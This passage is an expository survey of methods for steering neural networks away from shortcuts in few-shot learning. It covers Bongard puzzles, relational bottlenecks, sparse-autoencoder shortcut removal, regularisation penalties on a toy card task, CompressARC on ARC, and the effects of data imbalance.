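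The researchers tested three simple classifiers: one that uses class prototypes, one that takes a vote among the nearest support images, and a support vector machine. The table shows their accuracy before and after standardisation. Guessing gives 50%.

| Classifier | Bongard-LOGO | Photographs (Bongard-HOI) | Bongard's own puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 67.1% → 73.0% | 68.9% → 71.1% | 57.5% → 57.8% |
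| Support vector machine | 69.2% → 74.0% | 69.6% → 71.0% | 60.1% → 61.3% |
| Nearest images | 64.4% → 74.2% | 63.4% → 69.4% | 56.8% → 58.1% |

The gains on Bongard-LOGO, about 5 to 10 points, are large for such a simple step. On Bongard's own puzzles they are barely noticeable, perhaps because the network had trained only on Bongard-LOGO figures. People still do much better. On Bongard-LOGO, amateurs average 83% and experts 94%, and on the photographs people average 91%. Raghuraman and colleagues raised the Bongard-LOGO score to 75.3% by training a transformer on many puzzles to produce the classifier. They report that Song and Yuan reached averages in the 80% range in 2024 with larger networks.

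Only part of the gain comes from removing what a puzzle's images share. The support vector machine did just as well (71.2%) when the researchers calculated *μ* and *σ* once from the whole training set of photographs. The prototype method kept about half of its gain and the nearest-image method about two fifths. The rest presumably depends on the individual puzzle.

Standardisation needs little outside knowledge, because it assumes only that a feature shared by both sides is not the answer, which is true of any puzzle that contrasts two sets. However, it does not remove irrelevant features that vary. It would change nothing on the eight cards, because each property already divides them into two groups of four.

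Standardisation can do harm because it gives every feature the same spread. In the earlier linear example, the minimum-norm solution did much better when the relevant input was ±3 instead of ±1. Standardisation would remove that advantage by rescaling ±3 to ±1. It helps when the irrelevant features have the larger spread.

### Passing on only comparisons

Some tasks depend only on the relations between objects. Whether two pictures are the same, for example, doesn't depend on whether they show dogs or planes. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "relational bottleneck" for any mechanism that lets only relations between objects through to the part of the network that produces the answer.

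A hundred different pictures form 10,000 ordered pairs, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign one of two labels to every pair. If the last part of the network receives only "same" or "different", there are only four ways, and one example of each kind is enough to determine which is correct. This restriction also avoids the problem of telling YY from YZ when the letters are new, because an identical pair of new letters produces the same signal as an identical pair of old ones.

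*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduces the emergent symbol binding network, which uses a memory to restrict the information that reaches its controller, the part that produces the answer. A separate encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers. The controller generates a tag for the picture, and the memory stores the list and the tag together. When the next picture arrives, the network compares the new picture's list with each stored list by taking their dot product, which means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. The controller then receives a mixture of the stored tags, weighted by similarity, and a number for the quality of the match, but never the encoder's lists.

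The researchers tested the network on four tasks with 100 written characters. In all but the easiest version of each task, the test used only characters absent from the training problems. In the hardest version of the same–different task, the network trained on just four problems, made from two characters. The other three tasks, which included completing a pattern such as ABA, used five training characters and a few hundred problems in their hardest versions. The network was right at least 95% of the time on new characters in all four tasks. None of the other designs, including a transformer and networks with an ordinary memory, achieved this in the hardest versions.

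All the networks in this comparison also standardised their features within each problem, much as Raghuraman and colleagues do. Without that step, accuracy on new characters was significantly lower. The high scores therefore depend on two restrictions, not on the memory design alone.

*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) describes CoRelNet, a simpler design without the memory. CoRelNet calculates a similarity score for every pair of pictures, arranges the scores in a table, and passes only the table to a small fully connected network. For the sequence dog, cat, dog, the scores are high when a picture is paired with itself or its copy and low otherwise. The sequence plane, car, plane gives practically the same table.

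The researchers trained several designs on figures made of five squares and tested them on figures made of six. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | CoRelNet | Symbol binding network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7% | 60.9% | 96.3% |
| Are the outer two of three objects the same? | 96.6% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7% | 81.1% | 50.3% |
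| Do colour and shape each match? | 47.2% | 31.2% | 89.1% |

CoRelNet has a clear advantage on the row patterns, where the transformer performs at chance. The symbol binding network did much worse on sameness than in its original tests. These puzzles present the nine cells of a grid one after another, so its performance seems to depend on the format of the task.

To check whether the restriction itself was responsible, the researchers gave the last part of the network the encoder's lists as well as the similarity scores. Accuracy on new characters fell. That part of the network still had the similarity scores, so the fall is good evidence that withholding the lists was useful.

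A bottleneck can remove information that a task needs. The colour and shape task has four possible answers, depending on which of the two properties match, but CoRelNet has only one similarity score for each pair of objects. The transformer, which receives the objects' features, does far better. Webb and colleagues note in their 2023 review that a later design, the Abstractor, makes several comparisons in parallel and can represent one-way relations such as "greater than". *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025) still predicts that relational bottlenecks will have trouble with more complex relations.

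A shortcut can also survive inside the comparison. In another test, each character had an irrelevant background colour, and the task was to compare only the shapes. If an encoder stores shape and colour in separate parts of its list, the dot product is

(shape of 1 · shape of 2) + (colour of 1 · colour of 2).

Two different shapes on the same colour can therefore score higher than two identical shapes on different colours. CoRelNet worked without background colours even when its encoder was left at its random starting weights. Once background colours were added, a random encoder did poorly, and even a trained one struggled and often needed a strong L1 penalty on its output. CoRelNet was close to perfect on new shapes when the researchers separated the relevant property from the irrelevant one for it, by presenting shapes and colours as separate pictures. It could then ignore the scores for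 the colour pictures.

A relational bottleneck builds in an assumption from outside the training data, that the answer depends only on comparisons. This assumption is wrong for the rule "triangles are A", which depends on a property of a single card. A network that receives only comparisons between cards could apply this rule only by comparing each new card with labelled ones.

Later work supports the general idea but makes the bottleneck look less necessary. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, found that the bottleneck improved learning speed and accuracy on new data, and that the trained networks represented different properties separately. However, in the 2025 experiments on meta-learning and rich training described earlier, networks without a bottleneck learned to recognise sameness in new shapes or symbols.

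### Removing a known shortcut from a trained network

The methods so far act before or during training. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove a shortcut from a trained classifier without changing its weights. The method works on the list of numbers that the classifier's last layer receives. A single number in this list often mixes relevant and irrelevant features, so deleting it would also damage the classifier's use of core features.

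A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a longer list of numbers, called units, most of which are close to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the units. Researchers hope that each unit will then respond to one recognisable feature.

A person marks which of a small set of images contain the shortcut. The program calculates how strongly each unit correlates with these marks and sets the most strongly correlated 1% to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original list, and the classifier's unchanged last layer produces the answer.

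The researchers tested this on the bird photographs and on ISIC, a collection of skin tumour pictures. Half of the benign tumours in ISIC appear with a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The table shows the worst-group error. The runs with 50 labels used 25 images with the shortcut and 25 without it, all from one class. The runs with 100 labels used 25 images from each of the four groups. For comparison, the last column shows the error of a method that retrains only the last layer.

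| Data and network | Unchanged | Autoencoder, 50 labels | Autoencoder, 100 labels | Last layer retrained, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, ResNet50 | 66.5% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 79.4% |
| Tumours, AlexNet | 61.4% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 32.1% | 18.2% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 79.8% | 54.4% | 58.8% | 41.6% |

The autoencoder reduced the error in all four cases and improved average accuracy, so it did not remove too much of the core features. On birds, the result was weaker for AlexNet, an older and simpler network. The error stayed above 50%, and retraining the last layer worked better. The autoencoder probably did not separate background from bird as well in that network.

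Only the marking stage uses few examples. The classifier and the autoencoder were both trained on the full collections, so the results do not show that the method would work if a network had seen only 50 images in total. With 50 marked images, a unit unrelated to the shortcut typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with the marks by chance, so the program may delete some harmless units. This seems to matter little, since ResNet50's accuracy on birds stayed roughly level until the researchers had deleted more than 70% of the units.

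This method needs more specific knowledge than the others, because someone has to name the shortcut and find images with and without it. The choice of images matters too. Suppose the autoencoder had one unit for each property of the eight cards, and someone marked the red cards to remove colour. The colour unit would have a correlation of 1 with the marks. The shape unit would have the next highest correlation, 0.5, because triangles are mostly red in the table, and the size and position units would have correlations of 0. Deleting the top two units would therefore remove shape, the core feature, along with colour, the shortcut.

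Marking images from only one class avoids this. The four triangles all have the same shape, so shape cannot correlate with colour among them. But the class must include examples both with and without the shortcut. If all the triangles were red, marking only triangles could not separate shape from colour.

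## Regularising towards the intended rule

Hiding the colour of the eight cards makes "red is A" impossible to learn, even if that is the rule the card-maker intended. Regularisation leaves every rule learnable but changes which of the rules that fit the examples training is likely to find. It usually adds a penalty of strength *λ* to the loss, as in ridge regularisation. If the penalty is lower for the wrong rule, examples that contradict that rule can still outweigh the penalty, because every mistake raises the loss.

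### Penalties on weights and on scores

The toy network is a good test because, with the logistic loss and no penalty, it never labels the ninth card correctly. For an example with label *y* (+1 or −1) and score *s*, this loss is log(1 + e^(−*ys*)). The table shows the weights that minimise the average loss over the eight cards plus a penalty, for each of four penalties with *λ* = 0.1.

| Penalty on | Formula | Weight on shape | Weight on each other property | Ninth card's score |
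|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | *λ* × sum of *w*² | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.3 (B) |
| Absolute weights | *λ* × sum of absolute *w* | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 (A) |
| Squared scores | (*λ*/2) × average of *s*² | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 (A) |
| Logarithm of scores | *λ* × average of log(1 + *s*²) | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 (A) |

A model trained with the penalty on squared weights mislabels the ninth card at every penalty strength, because the penalty always keeps the shape weight below three times the others. With the squared loss, the same penalty did harm only when *λ* was above 0.5.

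The penalty on absolute weights puts all the weight on shape for any *λ* below 0.5, and sets all the weights to zero above that. Colour agrees with the label on six cards and disagrees on two, so starting from shape alone, adding a little weight to colour reduces the loss half as much as adding the same weight to shape. The penalty is the same for both, so colour gets no weight.

The last two penalties apply to the network's scores rather than its weights. Under the logistic loss alone, a higher score on the correct side is always better. The irrelevant properties raise this score most on cards 1 and 8, where all four properties agree with the label. With a penalty on squared scores, each card has a best score, which is 1.6 on the correct side when *λ* = 0.1. Only shape gives all eight cards the same score, so any weight on colour, size or position would push some cards above this value or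 leave others below it.

The penalty on squared scores is called spectral decoupling and dates from 2020. It was a remedy for "gradient starvation", in which an easy feature gives most examples such high scores that their losses barely change the weights, so the network stops learning other features from them. Puli and colleagues proposed margin control in 2023. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, and margin control aims to make margins equal rather than as large as possible. The logarithmic penalty in the table is one way to do this.

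These score penalties can stop a network from exaggerating an irrelevant feature, but they cannot distinguish between rules that give the training examples identical scores. In the earlier example with 20 training examples, one relevant input and a thousand coin tosses, infinitely many sets of weights give all 20 examples the same score. With a score penalty, gradient descent from zero reaches a multiple of the minimum-norm solution, which is right on 56% of new examples, the same as without the penalty. The L1 penalty still finds the relevant input in nearly every case.

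In a network with a hidden layer, the L1 penalty can apply to the weights that enter each hidden unit. Li, Gu and Ding (2020), in *The Efficacy of L1 Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived an early guarantee for this. Their network predicts a number by computing

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *σ*(**w**ⱼ · **x** + *b*ⱼ) + *a*₀,

where *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. They limit the sum of the absolute output weights *a*ⱼ to *V*. For each hidden unit, they also limit the sum of its absolute input weights plus the absolute value of *b*ⱼ. With enough hidden units and a suitable limit, the expected error above the unavoidable minimum is at most a constant times

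*V* × ((log *n*)/*n*)^(1/3).

The number of inputs does not appear in this bound. Without the limit on the first layer, the bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs. They also proved that if only *k* inputs matter and each hidden unit may use at most *k* inputs, the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of inputs. However, that limit on hidden units is hard to enforce when there are many inputs.

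This mathematical result describes the best-fitting network under these limits, for functions that are smooth enough, but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find that network. The bound is also weak for few examples, since it takes about 300 examples to halve its value at 20.

Each penalty reflects a guess about the intended rule. If the card-maker had used the points system, in which all four properties count, the penalty on absolute weights would favour the wrong answer for the ninth card.

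### Compressing a single puzzle

A penalty can also limit how much information a network uses to reproduce its examples. Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies this principle in a network called CompressARC. Its 76,000 weights start from random values for every ARC puzzle. The network trains only on that puzzle's demonstration pairs and the new input grid, then predicts the missing output grid.

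The idea is to find a short program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything at all in place of the missing grid. A program that stores every cell would be long. A shorter program has to exploit whatever the grids have in common, so the grid it prints in the empty place is likely to follow the same rule. Liao and Gu restrict the search to programs of one form:

1. A first seed, which is a number that determines the outcome of a random draw, produces a list of random numbers called *z*.
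2. The network turns *z* into a probability for each colour in each cell.
3. A second seed draws the actual colours from these probabilities, and they must match every known cell.

Longer seeds can force less likely outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, finding a seed that produces it takes about a thousand tries, and recording that seed takes about 10 bits. Finding the shortest program therefore means finding the distribution of *z* and the network weights that keep both seeds short.

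The length of the first seed depends on how far the distribution of *z* is from a standard normal. Liao and Gu consider a search that tries random values and accepts each with a probability that depends on how well it fits the desired distribution. They prove that the search accepts a value with probability at least a constant times e^(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the desired distribution and the standard normal. The expected number of tries is then at most a constant times e^KL, and the number of digits needed to write down the successful try grows in proportion to KL.

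Such a search would take far too long, so CompressARC never looks for the seeds. It draws *z* directly from the desired distribution and uses the expected seed lengths as its loss:

*L* = KL(*N*(*μ*, Σ) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)) + cross-entropy.

Here *μ* and Σ are the means and variances of *z*. A single number with mean *m* and standard deviation *v* contributes ½(*m*² + *v*² − 1 − log *v*²) to the first term. This is zero for a standard normal number, and about 9 bits if the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The cross-entropy adds −log *q* for each known cell, where *q* is the probability the network assigns to the correct colour. The cells of the missing grid add nothing, so the network can fill them in whatever way follows from the rest.

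Gradient descent adjusts *μ*, Σ and the network's weights together. The 2,000 steps take about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The program then submits two guesses, which are roughly the two grids the network produced most often during training.

### The design of the network

Reordering the examples, swapping colours, or rotating or flipping the grids in *z* changes the network's output in the same way. The network therefore treats all colours and directions alike unless *z* contains information that distinguishes them, which the KL term penalises. This favours symmetric rules, but *z* can still describe a rule in which red and blue have different roles.

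The network also stores information in separate tables for different combinations of properties. For instance, one table links colours to directions and another links rows to examples. Its layers perform operations that are useful for grids, such as shifting a picture by one cell or carrying the largest value seen so far across a row.

Liao and Gu followed the training on a puzzle in which lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box must be coloured according to its direction from the centre. After 50 steps, the network copied the dividing lines into the missing grid. By step 200 it produced patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 it gave the boxes on each side the right colours. At the end, only four of the 18 tables in *z* still contained information. They recorded the positions of the lines and the colour for each direction, which is close to how a person would describe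 the rule. In some repeated runs, one of these four tables lost its information, and the network then usually failed to solve the puzzle.

CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles in the original ARC collection and 34.75% of the 400 training puzzles, which are easier. On the evaluation puzzles, accuracy was 6% after 200 steps, 15% after 500 and 19.25% after 1,000, and changed little after that. With a thousand guesses instead of two, it would have solved 33.75% by the end of training, so for some puzzles the network produced the right grid but not often enough for it to be one of the two guesses.

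### How much is due to the loss?

For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, on each puzzle's demonstration pairs. It solved three of the 400 evaluation puzzles (0.75%). The gap is large, but the methods differ in several ways. The U-Net had neither the KL term nor the specially designed layers, and it automatically scored zero on puzzles whose input and output grids had different shapes.

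Liao and Gu report no results for their network without the KL term or for a U-Net with it, so the separate contributions of the loss and the design remain unknown. When they gave the U-Net randomly transformed copies of the grids, its accuracy on the training puzzles was 1%, compared with 2.5% without the copies. Showing a network the symmetries through examples was evidently not enough, though the difference is only six puzzles.

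What CompressARC can and cannot do suggests that its design matters a great deal. It can fill in gaps, crop, connect dots with lines and move shapes a short distance, but it cannot count, rotate shapes or continue a pattern over long distances. Liao and Gu believe that its abilities come from individual layers they designed to provide them. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, so the network has some built-in knowledge about ARC even though it trains only on the puzzle it is solving.

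Earlier work also shows that a preference for short descriptions is not enough to find the intended rule. In *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, Ferré (2021) searched for the shortest description of each puzzle without a neural network. The descriptions could mention only points, rectangles and a few simple masks, with sums and differences for positions and sizes. With 30 seconds per puzzle, the program solved 29 of the 400 training puzzles and six of the evaluation puzzles. Even with a good principle for choosing among descriptions, such a search will not select a rule that they cannot express briefly.

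The loss also omits the network's weights, which are a large part of the program. Even at one bit each, the 76,000 weights would make the program longer than a plain list of the cells in a typical puzzle. Seven grids of the maximum size, enough for three demonstration pairs and a new input, contain at most about 21,000 bits.

The network can therefore store information in its weights without penalty. Liao and Gu think this happened in a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape. Between steps 600 and 1,000, the information in one table of *z* fell sharply while the answer stayed the same, probably because the network had memorised it in its weights. They call not counting the information in the weights "somewhat reckless", and note that counting it would, under reasonable assumptions, add a penalty on squared weights.

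CompressARC is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can find useful rules from one puzzle, but weaker evidence that the method works because it minimises description length. The most direct test would be to train the same network without the KL term. The result also depends on the outputs of ARC puzzles, which can carry hundreds of bits per example, so it is little evidence about learning from ten examples with binary labels.

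### CompressARC beside other ARC results

The best models now solve over 96% of the original ARC puzzles, so 20% is low by current standards, but the result is interesting because the network uses so little data. Networks that train from scratch on many puzzles do considerably better. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that solved 44% of the original evaluation puzzles after training for an hour and a half on the training and evaluation puzzles together, without the answers to the test grids.

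On ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection from 2025, the gap to the best systems is wider. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 4% for CompressARC and 8% for TRM, the small network mentioned earlier. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later. It also reports that a network with 76 million weights, a thousand times as many as CompressARC, reached 35.69% after training from scratch. These scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

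Compression has also worked better with other kinds of program. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used search rather than a neural network to find readable programs that compress each puzzle. Their system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing time per puzzle. Built-in pattern detectors guided the search, so the system too relied on human knowledge about which rules are likely.

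### Keeping several rules and asking for one more label

Each of the penalties so far leads to a single rule. Diversify and Disambiguate (2022) instead keeps several rules that fit the labelled examples but give different answers on unlabelled ones. Someone then supplies a label that shows which rule to keep.

One network can hold several rules if it has several last layers, called heads, on top of shared hidden layers. Every head has to fit the labelled examples. A penalty then discourages the heads from giving related answers on unlabelled inputs. It uses their mutual information, which measures how much the answer of one head reveals about the answer of the other:

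*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

The sum covers all pairs of answers (*a*, *b*). Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head's answer is *a* and the second's is *b*, *p*(*a*) is the share on which the first head's answer is *a*, and *p*(*b*) is the share on which the second's is *b*.

In the card example, the unlabelled inputs can be the eight kinds of card that the table leaves out. Suppose the first head has learned "triangles are A". The table compares three rules the second head could learn, all of which fit the eight labelled cards.

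| Rule of the second head | Unlabelled cards with the same answer as "triangles are A" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of red, large and left | 0 of 8 | 1 bit |
| At least two of triangle, red and large | 4 of 8 | 0 bits |
| Points system | 6 of 8 | 0.19 bits |

Rules that always give opposite answers have the highest possible mutual information, because each answer determines the other. The penalty therefore favours the rule about triangle, red and large, which agrees with the first head on exactly half of the unlabelled cards. A penalty that rewarded different answers would favour the rule about red, large and left.

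Of the four rules, only "triangles are A" predicts A for the small blue triangle on the right. If the card-maker labels it A, that one label rules out the other three rules, which no penalty on squared weights could do with the logistic loss.

This works only if one of the heads has learned the intended rule. Suppose one head had learned the points system and the other the rule about red, large and left. Both give the same answer for the small blue triangle on the right, so nobody would ask for its label. They differ on a small red triangle on the right, and its label, A, would lead us to choose the points system, which still mislabels the ninth card.

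More heads reduce this risk but require more labels. Picking out one rule from all 256 that fit would take eight labels, one for each remaining kind of card. The method saves labels only because the network's inductive bias first narrows the choice to a few rules.

It also needs unlabelled inputs on which the correlation breaks. If the maker draws every triangle in red and everything else in blue, then "red is A" and "triangles are A" give the same answer on every card from that maker, labelled or not. The heads cannot disagree on these cards, and labelling one would not show which rule is right.

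### Choosing the strength without spare examples

Most penalties have a strength that someone must choose, usually by testing several values on held-back examples, called a validation set. With only ten examples, holding any back leaves even fewer for training, and the result is unreliable. A network that guesses at random has a one in eight chance of getting three held-back examples all right. If someone tries ten strengths and all ten networks guess independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

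Leave-one-out testing uses the examples more efficiently. It trains the network on all but one example, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each example. Suppose someone uses it on the eight cards to choose the strength *λ* of a penalty on squared weights, with the squared loss. The network gets all eight left-out cards right at every value of *λ*, although it mislabels the ninth card whenever *λ* is above 0.5. Comparing the size of the errors instead of counting mistakes would favour no penalty, which happens to be the right choice here. But this depends on having an input for shape and only three others.

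A larger validation set does not help if it contains the same coincidence as the training set. Suppose colour always matches the label in both the training and the validation cards, and a network recognises colours 99% of the time but triangles only 90% of the time. The regularisation strength with the best validation accuracy will then be one that makes the network rely on colour. Bombari and Mondelli's proof about ridge penalties, described earlier, gives an example of this.

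Liao and Gu found that a description-length loss worked well when they gave the cross-entropy more weight than the KL term, even though both terms are in bits and adding them unweighted would seem to avoid choosing a regularisation strength. They could learn this from other ARC puzzles. Anyone with many similar few-shot tasks can likewise choose one strength for all of them, but with only a single set of ten examples, they have to rely on prior knowledge about the rule.

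### When imbalance helps a network leave a shortcut

Balancing the training data, as in the subsampling described earlier, makes a shortcut no more accurate than chance. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where balancing was the worst choice for some networks. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

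Small transformers were trained on 16,384 lists, and the share of lists on which the shortcut gave the right label was varied. A run counted as successful if the network at some point labelled all 2,048 test lists correctly. The shortcut gave the wrong label on every test list. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Network | Shortcut right on 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
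| One layer, two attention heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

An attention head is the part of a transformer that compares items in the input. Imbalance kept one-layer networks relying on the shortcut, as most theories would predict, but it had the opposite effect on two-layer networks.

Chou and Hoang attribute this to what they call shortcut saturation. The network first learns the shortcut, and its loss on the lists where the shortcut works falls almost to zero. These lists then hardly change the weights, so the exceptions have more influence. In networks with two layers and two heads, the gradient from the exceptions at 90% was on average about 17 times as large as that from the other lists. Spectral decoupling treats the same saturation as a problem. Both views can be right, because saturation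 removes the training signal from the lists where the shortcut works but leaves it in the exceptions.

The larger gradient is not enough by itself. In networks with one layer and one head, it was about nine times as large at 90%, but none of these networks succeeded. Chou and Hoang say that their measurements show correlations and that they have not yet tested the cause directly.

Another possible explanation is simpler. A network has to know which terms are odd to tell whether their sum is odd, so learning whether the largest number is odd may be a useful first step. A shortcut that is right half the time doesn't help the network learn that step. A second experiment fits this explanation too. The label was the remainder when the sum was divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder when the first number was divided by three, which matches the label a third of the time by chance. Networks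 with two layers and two heads succeeded in none of the runs when the shortcut matched the label in 33% of examples, but in 93% of runs when it matched in 15% and 90% when it matched in 50%. The first number is informative at both of these other rates, since a remainder that matches less often than chance also narrows down the answer. If this explanation is right, imbalance may not help with a shortcut such as the background of a bird photograph, because learning the background isn't a step towards recognising the bird.

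The strength of regularisation also mattered. All the results in the table used weight decay of 0.1. With 0.4, when the shortcut was right on 90% of the lists, 21 of the 30 runs with two layers and two heads still succeeded at some point, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the level of the shortcut. Stopping training at the right moment would require examples on which the shortcut fails. A validation set without them would be misleading, because the one-layer networks trained with the shortcut right on 70% or 90% of the lists were right, on average, on 90% to 100% of the lists that agreed with the shortcut but on only 1% to 20% of those that did not.

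These experiments are not a reason to unbalance a handful of examples on purpose. At 90%, the training data contained more than 1,600 exceptions, and the networks went through the data up to 15,000 times. In a set of ten examples, the same share leaves one exception, which a network can easily memorise while using the shortcut for the other nine.
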